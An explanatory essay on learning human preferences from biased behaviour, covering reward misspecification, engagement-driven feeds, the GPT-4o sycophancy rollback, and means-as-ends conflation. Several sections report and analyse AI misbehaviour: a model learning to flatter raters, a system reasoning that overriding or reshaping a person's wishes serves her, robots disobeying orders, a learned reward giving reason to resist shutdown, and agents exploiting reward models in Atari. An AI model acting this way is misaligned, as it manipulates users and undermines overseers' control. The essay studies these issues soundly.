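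Observing her in different circumstances might help show which model is right. If temptation disappears when she orders in the morning, the learner with the correct model predicts crisps in 12% of her morning orders, while the plain Boltzmann learner still predicts them in 90%. But a learner may never get data on those orders. Steinhardt and Evans also worry about systems that have only short-term data on each person. A company that observes a million shoppers for one evening each could predict the next shopper's order very well without ever observing what anyone orders the following morning. Shah comments that this practical worry would disappear if the learner had a person's entire policy. Armstrong and Mindermann's learner has the entire policy, but it still cannot identify the right explanation without an assumption about when temptation is weaker.

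### Errors that change which policies look best

A wrong number in a reward function does no harm if a system would act the same way with the right one. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore count an error as harmful only if the inferred reward has different optimal policies from the true reward or, by a stricter standard, ranks policies in a different order. The stricter standard matters if a system can't find the best policy and has to choose among the others.

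By the looser standard, the Boltzmann model is quite robust. Given unlimited data and a correct account of the environment and discount rate, it recovers the right optimal policies as long as the person is always more likely to take a best action than a worse one. If the woman would rather go without crisps, the learner infers this correctly when she buys them on two evenings out of ten, whatever explains her lapses, but not when she buys them on nine. By the stricter standard, the model tolerates only a wrong β. A model that assumes people are perfectly rational tolerates no error by either standard.

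*Supervised Reward Inference* says this work shows that a wrong model of behaviour almost always produces an incorrect reward function. That is fair under the stricter standard but too pessimistic under the looser one, because people who usually do what is best for them can have many different biases.

The results are worse when the learner is wrong about how much someone discounts the future or how she thinks the world works. In the 2022 paper, any such error broke the guarantee, though Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount rate to give a nearly correct ranking of policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they found that a nearly correct rate does not guarantee this.

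Skalse and Abate measure how much two reward functions differ in the way they rank policies. They remove the parts of each function that never affect behaviour, scale what is left to the same size, and take half the distance between the results. A distance of 0 means that the two functions rank all policies identically, 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 means that they are more or less unrelated. A small distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, relative to how much is at stake. They prove that if the learner has the discount rate wrong by any amount, it cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5.

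Suppose the learner assumes that the woman multiplies a reward one step away by 0.99, when she really multiplies it by 0.98. Take any reward function that fits her behaviour, and add a bonus of 990 for entering the shop and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At the assumed rate, the penalty is worth 990 on entry and cancels the bonus, so the new function fits just as well. At her real rate, the penalty is worth only 980, so entering the shop gains her 10. A system that adopted this function and planned at her real rate would send her into the shop every evening. If the two rates differed by only 0.0001, a bonus and penalty a hundred times larger would have the same effect.

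Wrong beliefs about the environment cause a similar problem. Suppose the woman believes that a floor is slippery, so that a step to the right is equally likely to take her straight right, diagonally forwards or diagonally backwards. One reward function gives her 1 for any movement to the right. Another gives her −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right. Both functions reverse the signs for moving left. She expects an average of 1 from a step to the right under either function, so she would walk to the right with both. But on a floor that isn't slippery, the second function favours walking left. A learner that assumes she knows the floor is firm will conclude that she wants to go right, even though her true reward function may favour going left.

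Such preferences may be unrealistic. Hardly anybody values slipping diagonally, and a learner would need very odd initial assumptions to explain an evening snack with rewards of about 1,000. If no reward could exceed 10, the trick with the shop would shift the value of entering it by only about 0.1. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that they analyse the worst case, in which a single counterexample invalidates a guarantee, and that limiting the possible reward functions may restore it. The designer then has to be sure that the person's true reward function is among those that remain.

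This also explains much of the apparent conflict with Hong and colleagues, who assume that rewards have a maximum size and that exactly one reward function fits the data best. The shop example depends on many functions fitting equally well. Skalse and Abate reasonably object that several reward functions usually fit real data equally well, and that Hong and colleagues do not establish how often log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues themselves warn that anyone who relies on their bound when its conditions fail could get a catastrophically bad reward without knowing it.

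### Overestimating how rational people are

The Boltzmann model still works with a wrong β in this analysis because the learner sees the person's whole policy, including exactly how often she makes each choice. The wrong β then multiplies all the rewards by the same factor. Real learners often see only a few choices, and then β matters a great deal.

Ghosal and colleagues show that it is much safer to guess β too low than too high. If someone never makes mistakes, her true reward fits her choices as well as any other, whatever β the learner assumes. If she does make one, the probability that the learner assigns to that choice under her true reward shrinks exponentially as β rises. Suppose the learner is deciding whether going without crisps is better for the woman by 2 or worse by 2, and she buys them once. With β = 0.1, the learner considers this purchase 1.2 times as likely if going without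 is worse for her than if it is better. With β = 1 the ratio is about seven, and with β = 5 it is 22,000, so the learner can treat a single lapse as near proof that she is better off with crisps.

Ghosal and colleagues ran simulations on a grid of coloured tiles, with a reward for each colour. Simulated people could demonstrate a route, compare two routes, or stop a robot partway along one. To estimate β for each type of feedback, the researchers first collected five responses on each of four reward functions that the learner already knew. The learner then inferred an unknown reward function from five more responses. When the simulated people made far more errors than β = 1 implies, a learner with the fitted β had much lower regret than one that assumed β = 1, and did about as well as one that knew the true β.

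Fitting β also reduced regret for people with some systematic biases, namely short-sightedness and caring mainly about the most intense moment of an experience. In one test, on simulated people with both biases, regret was measured on a scale where 0 is the best possible result and 1 is no better than acting at random. The average was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 for a learner that knew the biases exactly. The margins of error were around 0.1, so the last two results are hard to tell apart.

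Fitting β on known rewards did not help with optimism, where people overestimate the chance of good outcomes, because the β that best described an optimist varied from one reward function to another. With extreme short-sightedness, the Boltzmann rule described people's behaviour well, but about equally well for every reward function. Here too, a good fit is little evidence that the learner has found the right reward.

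People are also more reliable at some kinds of feedback than others, so using one β for every kind can mislead a learner. In a study of seven people, Ghosal and colleagues deliberately made demonstrations difficult. Participants steered with arrow keys at six steps a second and kept sliding if they hesitated. Comparisons were easy and had no time limit. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, and the researchers fitted β on four of the reward functions and tested it on the fifth. Fitting β significantly reduced regret for demonstrations but made no significant difference for comparisons, because people made few mistakes on them. The benefit was especially large when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request, since it could request more of the kind people were good at.

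These results are useful for setting up a robot, but they don't show that a fitted β accounts for temptation. The participants could read the reward function on the screen, and their mistakes came mostly from awkward controls. Researchers can't assign the woman a known taste for crisps and then measure how often she acts against it.

### What each result measures

Some of the disagreement about sensitivity comes from different ideas of what counts as a large error. In the table below, a positive number means the woman is better off without crisps, and a negative number means she is better off with them. Regret is what she loses in an evening if an assistant acts on the inferred number.

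| True value | Inferred value | Distance between the numbers | Difference in ranking (0 to 1) | Regret per evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The first row shows the result of a badly wrong β and plenty of data. By Hong and colleagues' measure the error is enormous, but the assistant still leaves out the crisps. The error would matter only if the assistant had to weigh crisps against something whose value it had learned on a different scale, such as money. Similarly, in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, a learner that assumed too low a β inferred rewards that were further from the true ones, but its regret was about the same.

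The second row explains another of Skalse and Abate's results, that completely reversing a preference ranking can change observed behaviour only slightly. With β = 1, someone who is better off without crisps by 0.01 buys them on 49.75% of evenings, and someone who is better off with them by 0.01 buys them on 50.25%. A learner could easily confuse these people, but the mistake would leave them barely worse off. Skalse and Abate agree that this example alone is not very worrying. Their theorem still holds if every reward function must have a certain overall size, because large bonuses and penalties that cancel out can make up that size while the real preference stays tiny. Even then, the practical loss can be just as small.

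The third row shows the mistake that value learning most needs to avoid, and all three measures detect it. In the earlier example, a model got the direction wrong only once it left out nearly half of the temptation.

None of these measures shows what happens when a system uses the inferred reward in a new environment. Hong and colleagues compared reward parameters because they couldn't know where a system would be used, and some environments will magnify even a small error. Misjudging the value of a bag of crisps by 0.1 hardly matters when the woman buys one, but the error grows to 100 if an assistant can order a thousand. Skalse and Abate similarly find that only a change of starting point is always safe. If the discount rate or the effects of actions change, none of the standard models can guarantee the right optimal policy, even if the model describes the person perfectly.

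*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more recent result that limits the loss across a chosen family of environments. It considers a person whose behaviour fits a reward function close to the true one, for example because she is slightly mistaken about the aim of a task. The learned reward then transfers about as well as she performs herself, apart from the usual error due to limited data. Her performance is measured by the most value she loses, under the true reward, in any environment of the family. A wrong β again only rescales the reward, provided the rescaled reward stays within the allowed size. The proof excludes people who never make random errors, because those errors make the reward identifiable.

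This would be an excellent guarantee for a system that learns from a skilled surgeon or a careful driver, but it is much less useful to the woman with the crisps. She loses 2 on nine evenings out of ten, so an assistant could lose her about as much and still meet the guarantee.

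## What each mistake costs the person served

An error in the inferred reward affects the woman only through the assistant's actions. The assistant can give her crisps she would be better off without or withhold crisps that are worth it to her, and one mistake may harm her more than the other.

### The cost of one evening

Suppose a bag of crisps does her 5 units of harm later on, whatever her reason for eating it. If she buys it out of temptation, her enjoyment is worth 3, so an assistant that supplies the bag leaves her 2 worse off. If she buys it because she loves crisps, her enjoyment is worth 8, so an assistant that withholds the bag costs her 3. With p as the probability that buying is a bias,

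expected loss from supplying = 2p

expected loss from withholding = 3 × (1 − p)

The losses are equal at p = 0.6. An assistant that thinks temptation is only slightly more likely than not should therefore keep supplying the crisps, because withholding a real pleasure would harm the person more than indulging a weakness.

Repetition doesn't change this if both mistakes last equally long, but often they don't. Suppose she complains on the first evening without crisps, but takes 30 evenings to realise that a full cupboard is bad for her. If she is giving in to temptation, supplying the crisps now leads to a loss of 60 before she stops it, while withholding them from a crisps lover still leads to a loss of only 3. The expected losses are equal when p is just under 5%. By this calculation, an assistant should hide the crisps from almost everyone until they complain.

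Hardly anyone would want such an assistant, because the calculation leaves out consent. Suppose being overruled does the woman 1 unit of harm each evening, even when the result is good for her. For a single evening, the assistant would then need to be more than 80% confident before withholding the crisps. If being overruled does her 2 units of harm, that equals the harm from the crisps each evening, so the assistant shouldn't withhold them even when it is certain, however slow she is to notice the harm they do. The harm of being overruled may shrink or vanish if she agreed to it beforehand, as Alice did when she told her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food.

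The sum also assumes that she can make up a loss later. She can buy the bag tomorrow if she misses it today, but she can't undo ten years of a poor diet. With other choices, withholding is the irreversible mistake. If an assistant delays booking a flight because it thinks its user is being impulsive, he could miss his last chance to visit a dying friend.

### When a platform treats engagement as preference

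The best evidence of how mistaking biases for preferences harms people comes from social media, where companies have long ranked posts by how users are likely to react. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a tweet or spend at least two minutes on it.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether Twitter's algorithm gave people what they wanted. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers compared these with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants saw the tweets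 in random order, without being told which list each came from, and said how each made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the most recent tweets. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much the ratings of the most recent tweets varied.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
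| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political tweets the algorithm chose were also more hostile to the other political side and left readers feeling worse about it. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with this algorithm than with a chronological feed. So for political tweets, the algorithm increased engagement while choosing posts that people said they wanted less.

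The small positive figure for all tweets means that engagement was a slightly useful guide to what people wanted overall. It was misleading mainly for political tweets, so a company that stopped using it altogether would discard some real preferences.

The result could also mean that some people enjoy a political fight but don't like to admit it in a survey, just as the woman may say she would rather not eat crisps because that is what people say. The study can't rule this out, although participants also reported feeling angrier, which at least shows that the fight had a downside. The differences in what people wanted were small, and the participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. The study also measured immediate reactions, not lasting harm. Other researchers changed the ranking on Facebook and Instagram for up to three months and found no significant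 effect on how hostile people felt towards the other political side.

Milli and colleagues then ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by how much the person said they wanted them, and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side, and less hostile because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed.

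People may prefer, on reflection, to hear mostly from those who agree with them. A designer could also treat this as a bias and correct for it, for example by ranking hostile tweets lower whenever a reader's answers rate tweets equally. In a test, this greatly reduced attacks on the other side without showing readers more from their own side. But the readers had not asked for this rule, and a designer who adds it is no longer just finding out what they want.

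### Longer visits and happier users

Twitter's owners had commercial reasons to increase engagement, so the study doesn't show whether a company that only wanted to please its users would have done better. Kleinberg and colleagues model such a company mathematically, assuming it can observe only how long people stay on its platform.

A visit in their model has two parts. At first the user wants to be there, and after each item there is a probability q that she still wants more. Each item is worth v to her, compared with W for whatever else she could be doing. Once she has had enough, she gains nothing from further items, but after each one there is a probability m that impulse carries her on to the next. The averages are

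items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + m/(1 − m)

value per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × m/(1 − m)

In both formulas, the first term covers the part she wants and the second covers the part she doesn't. She can foresee how a visit will go, so she stays away if its value would be negative. In the table, v is 2 and W is 1.

| Content | q | m | Items per visit | Value per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
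| Somewhat tempting | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very tempting | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As tempting as she will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Slightly more tempting still | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |
| Interesting for longer, not tempting | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A visit of ten items can be worth 10 to a user or nothing, and the platform can't tell which from the visit's length. If the platform keeps making its content more tempting, her visits will grow steadily until she abruptly quits. In this model, the platform learns what the visits are worth to her only when she quits, although she knows all along.

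Removing everything that tempts her would also be a mistake. Suppose tempting items are also better, so that v rises from 2 towards 3 as m rises from 0 towards 1, while q stays at 0.8. Her visits are then worth most, about 6.5, when m is about 0.55. A platform that treated every impulse as a bias and removed all temptation would give her 5, a loss of 1.5 a visit. A platform that maximised the length of her visits would make them worth nothing to her, a loss of 6.5. Different numbers would change the gap between these losses, but in the model, the longest visits in cases like this are always worth nothing to her, because the platform can keep adding temptation until she is about to leave.

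Real users are probably worse than this at predicting how a visit will go. Someone who expects to watch one video but watches 20 will keep coming back after the visits stop being worth it, and the mistake will last longer.

### Answers that people like too much

Similarly, if people give higher ratings to answers that flatter them, a language model trained on those ratings will learn to flatter. Even a weak preference can have this effect. If 55% of raters choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers, the reward model scores that answer about 0.2 higher. Training then pushes the language model towards flattery in every similar conversation, much as it pushed models towards the biased answers in the experiments with biased labels.

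OpenAI encountered the problem on a large scale in April 2025. It released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too agreeable. OpenAI said the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had probably weakened another signal that kept flattery in check. It had made several changes at once, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

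Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead. The trial, like the training, relied on whether people liked the answers, so it was poorly suited to revealing that they liked them for the wrong reasons. Once the model was public, users could compare their conversations, and complaints came within days. Subtler flattery that no one finds ridiculous enough to share could last much longer.

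Here too, removing all of it would be a mistake. Someone who asks for encouragement before a job interview may really want encouragement, and a model that replied with a list of weaknesses would treat a reasonable wish as vanity. The same encouragement could seriously harm someone who asks whether to stop taking a medicine.

### A system that gains by overriding someone

Companies that optimise for engagement or ratings give people too much of what they respond to. A system that distrusts people's responses could make the opposite mistake and decide for them. In an appendix to their 2018 paper, Armstrong and Mindermann show why a system trying to serve someone's real preferences might do this.

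They let the system either leave a person alone, in which case she follows her usual policy, or override her, in which case she perfectly pursues whatever reward function the system selects. They say a system overrides someone's reward function if it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour leads to high regret by that function. Overriding ranges from manipulative advertising to drugs and forced brain surgery.

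Suppose the system knows that the woman is better off by 2 each evening she goes without crisps, and that she buys them on nine evenings out of ten. Left alone, she loses an average of 1.8 an evening. If the system makes her pursue her own reward function perfectly, she loses nothing. The system therefore gains by taking over, and gains more the less rational she is. Under this definition, leaving her alone also counts as overriding her, because her usual behaviour has high regret and the definition has no neutral starting point.

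Even a perfectly rational person may not be safe from a system that can change what she pursues. After such a change, one could say that she still has her old reward function and the system has forced her to act against it, or that the new pursuit is what she really values in her new situation. The second description is far-fetched, but a system that gives it a small probability can exploit it by making her pursue something very easy to satisfy.

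For example, suppose that a rational woman's life scores 5 by her own reward function. The system could make her want to tap the table whenever she passes it. Her life would then score 10 by the new function and, because tapping a table is hardly any trouble, 4.98 by the old one. If the system gives the new function a 1% chance of being right, it expects

0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 4.98 = 5.03

This is slightly more than 5, so the system has a reason to turn her into a table-tapper. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a large enough reward outweighs a tiny probability that God exists.

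One objection is that nobody may change a woman's wishes without her permission, whatever the calculation favours. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this is the main gap in their account, which doesn't yet capture ideas such as mental integrity or self-determination. The crisps calculation had the same gap until it counted the harm of being overruled. Deciding how much weight to give that harm takes another normative assumption, and if a designer gives it too little, a capable system will still find cases where the calculation favours overriding people.

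Overriding is especially dangerous when the system has misread a preference as a bias. A woman who loves crisps will complain if an assistant leaves them off her order. If the assistant has instead changed her so that she no longer reaches for them, she still loses 3 units of reward every evening by her original reward function, but nothing she does reveals the mistake.

### When a robot should disobey

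A less drastic way to overrule people is to disobey them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order from a person at each step and decides whether to follow it. The person knows her own reward function but sometimes gives a bad order, and the robot learns about her preferences from her orders.

They prove that a robot with a correct model of the person never does worse, on average, than one that always obeys, and that it does better unless she is perfectly rational. Suppose she likes plain crisps but taps the button for salt and vinegar one time in ten. After enough orders, the robot can recognise the slip and send plain. In the long run, it obeys her only when her order is the best one. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain for her, but the longer it needs to work out what she likes, because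 her orders are less informative.

In the simulations, the person's errors were random, as they are under the Boltzmann rule. A robot that assumed the woman's errors were also random would mistake her nightly lapses for a preference for crisps and obey her. A robot with an accurate model of temptation would refuse on most evenings and make her better off, leaving aside any harm from being overruled. A robot that overestimated the temptation would be just as confident in refusing a woman who loves crisps.

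The researchers also simulated a robot that didn't know about some of the things the person cared about. It disobeyed more often than it should have, and it could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. For example, an assistant that knows about price and nutrition but not about company might notice that the woman orders crisps only when her sister visits. Since price and nutrition don't explain these orders, it could treat them as slips and cancel them.

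A robot that considered too many features did much better. It obeyed more often than a robot with the correct list, because it could find more possible reasons for an order, and it still gained from disobeying in the end. A designer who isn't sure whether people care about having company should therefore include it as a feature.

The robot can also check its own model. In the simulations, it obeyed the first ten orders regardless of its own estimates, and calculated how many it would have followed if each had been the only order it had seen. With a complete list of features and the simplest method of inference, a robot should nearly always follow the first order it sees. If it would often have refused, its list is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

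Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually judge for themselves when to follow orders, but should err towards obedience for now. Armstrong and Mindermann use the same argument to reach a darker conclusion, that a robot would best serve an irrational person's preferences by taking control away from her. Both conclusions follow from counting only how well the person's preferences are satisfied. Milli and colleagues avoid the second conclusion partly because the robot in their 2017 paper can disobey orders but can't change the person who gives them.

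### Instructions, intentions and paternalism

In *Should robots comply with our instructions or intentions?*, a paper for the 2026 Human-Robot Interaction conference, Horter and colleagues found that in some circumstances people prefer a machine to act on the intention behind their words rather than obey them literally. This supports an assistant that sends plain crisps when the woman taps the wrong button. It gives much weaker support to one that refuses her the crisps she meant to order, because her words then match her intention and the assistant is acting on a deeper wish it has attributed to her.

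An informal online poll came closer to the second case. Robohub's *Should a carebot bring an alcoholic a drink?* describes Jack, who lost the use of his right side in a stroke and needs daily help with meals. His doctor has advised a healthy diet to reduce the risk of another stroke, but Jack orders his care robot to bring him junk food. Among 325 responses to this case and the one about the alcoholic, people's attitudes depended significantly on who owned the robot. Ownership doesn't change how much the food would harm Jack or how much he would enjoy it, so people were evidently weighing something besides his welfare, such as who has the right to give the robot orders.

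The core of the charge of paternalism is that when a system overrules people for their own good, it may be wrong about what is good for them, and even if it is right, the decision may not be its to make. Horter and colleagues ask what it could mean to recover a person's true preference when it isn't the one she expressed or chose.

They cite experiments that show where people choose badly, and they also point out that people often accept a language model's advice with little questioning. A bias that a model picks up from its raters can therefore spread to users who might not have made the mistake themselves. This second reply is stronger because it separates the rater from the person the model serves. A developer who gives less weight to a mistaken vote about the Linda problem doesn't restrict the rater's choices in her own life.

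The reply doesn't apply to users, however. If the developer has also discounted raters who prefer to insure against a large loss, cautious users will get advice based on other people's attitude to risk, and they won't know that the developer discounted raters like them. The developer could reduce the problem by having the model tell users that the answer depends on how much risk they are willing to take.

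A defender of paternalism could rightly add that obeying isn't neutral, because the shop put the crisps next to the till and an assistant that fills every order lets that decision stand. But this justifies countering the shop's influence more readily than it justifies refusing the order. The assistant can remind the woman of what she said at breakfast and still let her buy the crisps, a choice she loses if it deletes them from her order without telling her.

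### Who notices, and how soon

The woman would soon notice an empty cupboard, but people can only miss what they know about. A reader won't notice that their feed leaves out thoughtful posts from the other political side, and a user won't notice that their chatbot never mentions an option it has classed as irrational.

In such cases the earlier result reverses. If she takes 30 evenings to notice that something is being withheld, but only one to notice that she is being given something she doesn't want, the losses are equal only when p is about 98%, even if being overruled does her no harm. An assistant should therefore be almost certain that it is dealing with a bias before it hides options. It needs less confidence if it leaves something out openly and restores it on request.

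When a system gives someone too much of something, she is often the first to notice, but she may blame herself. Someone who regrets an evening of scrolling may resolve to have more willpower, and the platform's data includes neither the regret nor the resolution. The company sees longer visits or higher ratings and has reason to think things are going well. It could find out sooner by asking people afterward whether they were glad of what they got, as Milli and colleagues did with tweets, although people may not have a settled answer.

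In the systems most people use today, mistaking biases for preferences probably does more harm overall. Each loss is usually small, but the systems repeat it for millions of people, and the figures companies watch most closely can improve as the loss grows. Mistaking preferences for biases is worse the less people can work around a system. If the woman's assistant refuses her crisps, she can walk to the shop. Jack would notice a refusal just as quickly, but he depends on the robot for his meals, so he might only be able to complain.

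## Whether a mistake changes final goals or only hinders their pursuit

An assistant can leave the woman with an unwanted bag of crisps because it plans badly or because it has the wrong aim. She may not be able to tell which from a single evening, but the difference matters more as the assistant becomes more capable.

Suppose the assistant has learned the right objective, which is to give her evenings without crisps. But it learned to plan meals from people's own schedules and picked up the planning fallacy, so it underestimates how long dinner takes to cook. Dinner is late, she gets hungry, and she goes to the shop. The copied bias hinders the assistant's pursuit of its goal but doesn't change the goal. A better reasoner with the same goal would notice that dinner keeps running late and start earlier.

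If the assistant has instead concluded from her purchases that she likes crisps, it has a new final goal. As its reasoning improves, it will get her more crisps. Asking whether greater capability would reduce or increase the harm can therefore help identify what kind of mistake a system has made.

| Mistake | Where it ends up | Example | Effect of better reasoning on the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system copies a human bias into its own reasoning | In its planning, while the objective stays right | It starts dinner too late | Shrinks it |
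| It reads a bias as a preference | In the learned objective, as a new final goal | It keeps her cupboard full | Enlarges it |
| It reads a preference as a bias | Nowhere, so the objective lacks something she values | It gives her enjoyment of crisps no weight | Enlarges it |
| It reads a belief about means as a preference | In the learned objective, as an end that she values only as a means | It refuses her crisps even after a new recipe makes them harmless | Enlarges it |

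Leaving a preference out of an assistant's objective does more harm as the assistant becomes more capable. If the objective gives no weight to a person's enjoyment of food, the assistant will sacrifice that enjoyment for any gain elsewhere, however small. A less capable assistant misses most chances to do this, but a more capable one could replace everything the person likes to eat with something very slightly healthier.

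This test works only if capability means skill at reasoning, because a larger budget can let an overconfident assistant do more damage even if its goal is right, and further training on biased ratings can strengthen a bias. There is some evidence that copied biases shrink as models improve. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 language models and found answers consistent with a human bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. Larger models reduced the bias by up to 39.5%. Bini, Cong and colleagues saw a similar trend for beliefs.

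A mistake in one model's reasoning can also end up in another model's goals. If the judge in Horter and colleagues' method wrongly flags a rating as biased, that error becomes part of the other model's learned objective, where better reasoning will no longer remove it.

### When a means becomes an end

A system can learn a wrong final goal from someone who has made no mistake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them more, but look for a healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and eats them for her health. If it wrongly assumed that she liked the taste, it would have the wrong final goal and keep serving her food she dislikes.

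Marklund and colleagues constructed a small environment in which a system that pursues a means to something people want ends up with the worst possible result. This is surprising because people value the means for what it leads to, so pursuing it should at least take the system in the right direction.

They distinguish the reward of a state, which is what the person gets from being in it, from its value, which also counts the rewards she can expect afterwards if all goes well. Vegetables have a low reward for Alice but a high value. A learned reward function conflates the two if, apart from its scale and zero point,

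learned reward = (1 − d) × reward + d × value

The number d is the degree of conflation, which is above 0 and at most 1.

Their environment has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0. At each step, a system that tries to leave it has only a small probability ε of reaching the intermediate state, which stands for the instrumental goal and gives a reward of −1. The system can stay there or move on to the final goal, which gives a large reward M. After one step at the final goal, it always returns to the common state.

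With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, a system that pursues the final goal spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns 999 every 102 steps, or about 9.8 a step.

Now suppose the learned reward assigns 50 to the intermediate state instead of −1. Pursuing the final goal appears to earn 1,050 every 102 steps, about 10.3 a step, while staying in the intermediate state appears to earn 50 a step. The system therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 a step, the lowest average any policy can get. A system that chose between moving and staying by tossing a coin would earn about 4.9 a step, more than the system that plans perfectly for the wrong reward.

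The credit of 50 is a twentieth of the reward for the final goal, and any credit above about 9.9 would have had the same effect. If the mistake is conflating reward with value, a learned reward that is about 99% true reward and just over 1.1% value is enough to trap the system. So little value is enough because the intermediate state is only one step from the final goal, which makes its value 979 higher than the common state's.

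Marklund and colleagues generalise this in their Theorem 1. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises the learned reward earns a true reward of −1. For a degree of at least 10%, their proof covers any M above 900 with any ε below about 0.033. The calculation above shows that the trap can appear at much lower degrees.

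### How comparisons turn a means into an end

Learned rewards can credit a means because people look ahead when they compare things. In the standard way of learning from short clips of behaviour, the learner assumes that a person adds up the rewards within each clip and tends to choose the higher total. But someone who wants a robot to reach some treasure will prefer a clip in which it moves towards the treasure, even if it reaches the treasure in neither clip. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a more realistic score:

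score of a clip = rewards within the clip + value the person expects after it ends

The person then chooses between clips using the Boltzmann rule. Under this model, a chess player who cares only about winning can still prefer a clip in which the opponent loses a queen.

Theorem 2 of the 2026 paper covers the case where people choose in this way but the learner assumes that they count only what is in the clip. Each comparison shows two moves from the same state. The reward of that state cancels out, so the choice depends only on the values of the states where the moves lead. With unlimited data, and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant, so the degree of conflation is 1. The theorem applies to any environment with a finite number of states.

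Theorem 3 returns to the three-state environment and shows that a system with this learned reward stays in the intermediate state for every ε between 0 and 1, provided that

M > (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²)

If ε is 0.01, M only has to be slightly above 1.01. The trap therefore exists almost whenever reaching the final goal is worth the penalty of 1. With longer clips, the standard method learns a mixture of reward and value instead of pure value, and Marklund and colleagues expect it to fail in the same way.

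The person in these theorems has no bias and correct expectations, and she looks ahead, as nearly everyone does. By contrast, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan had to give the person a very strange quirk for a tiny modelling error to make the inferred reward badly wrong.

A learner can avoid the mistake by estimating the reward and the expected value separately. Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side, and so thought the other corners were excellent places to be. The two people's choices between clips differed, but the learner recovered the same reward function from both. When the clips in each pair ended in different places, the learner needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the error down to 0.1 on a scale from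 0 to 1. It learned faster when both clips ended in the same place, because the expected values then cancelled out.

So a false belief about means doesn't have to become a final goal. However, the simulated people chose exactly as the learner's formula assumed, and the formula separates goals from beliefs but not from temptation. If crisps tempt the woman while she compares two clips of her evening, the learner will count that temptation as part of the reward.

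### Where a system could get stuck

Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make an environment sensitive to conflation. Some states must have a high reward but be impossible to visit often. Others must have a high value and be easy to visit often, but give a reward well below average. Theorems 1 and 3 cover only the three-state environment, and nobody has yet proved a general version. The definition of conflation is probably too strict for real learned rewards, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

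Their main practical example is an imagined AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist might ask a patient to resist washing her hands for a minute, then for gradually longer periods. A reward model trained on comparisons of therapy transcripts could reward the first short success. Because a cured patient leaves, an AI therapist maximising this reward would keep arranging one-minute successes and never move on. Its makers would surely notice and correct this, but the system might then get stuck at another step.

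They also describe an unusual way an AI system could come to resist shutdown. If its users want it to shut down and the learned reward gives credit for steps towards shutting down, the system could stay on to keep collecting that credit. The usual worry is instead that a system will stay on as a means to whatever else it is pursuing.

The best-known real case comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), in which agents learned to play nine games from an expert's play and from comparisons of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds, without seeing the score. The researchers then froze the reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents. In three games, the new agents' learned reward rose while their real score collapsed. In one of these, Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a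 key, but the agent climbed the ladder and stayed there.

Marklund and colleagues take this as a sign of conflation, since the learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder. The case shows that a system can get stuck on a means that its reward model rewards. It is weaker evidence that human foresight led the model to reward that means, because a program that compared clips by the game's own score seems to have supplied the labels for the frozen models. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the exploitation to imprecise timing in the learned rewards.

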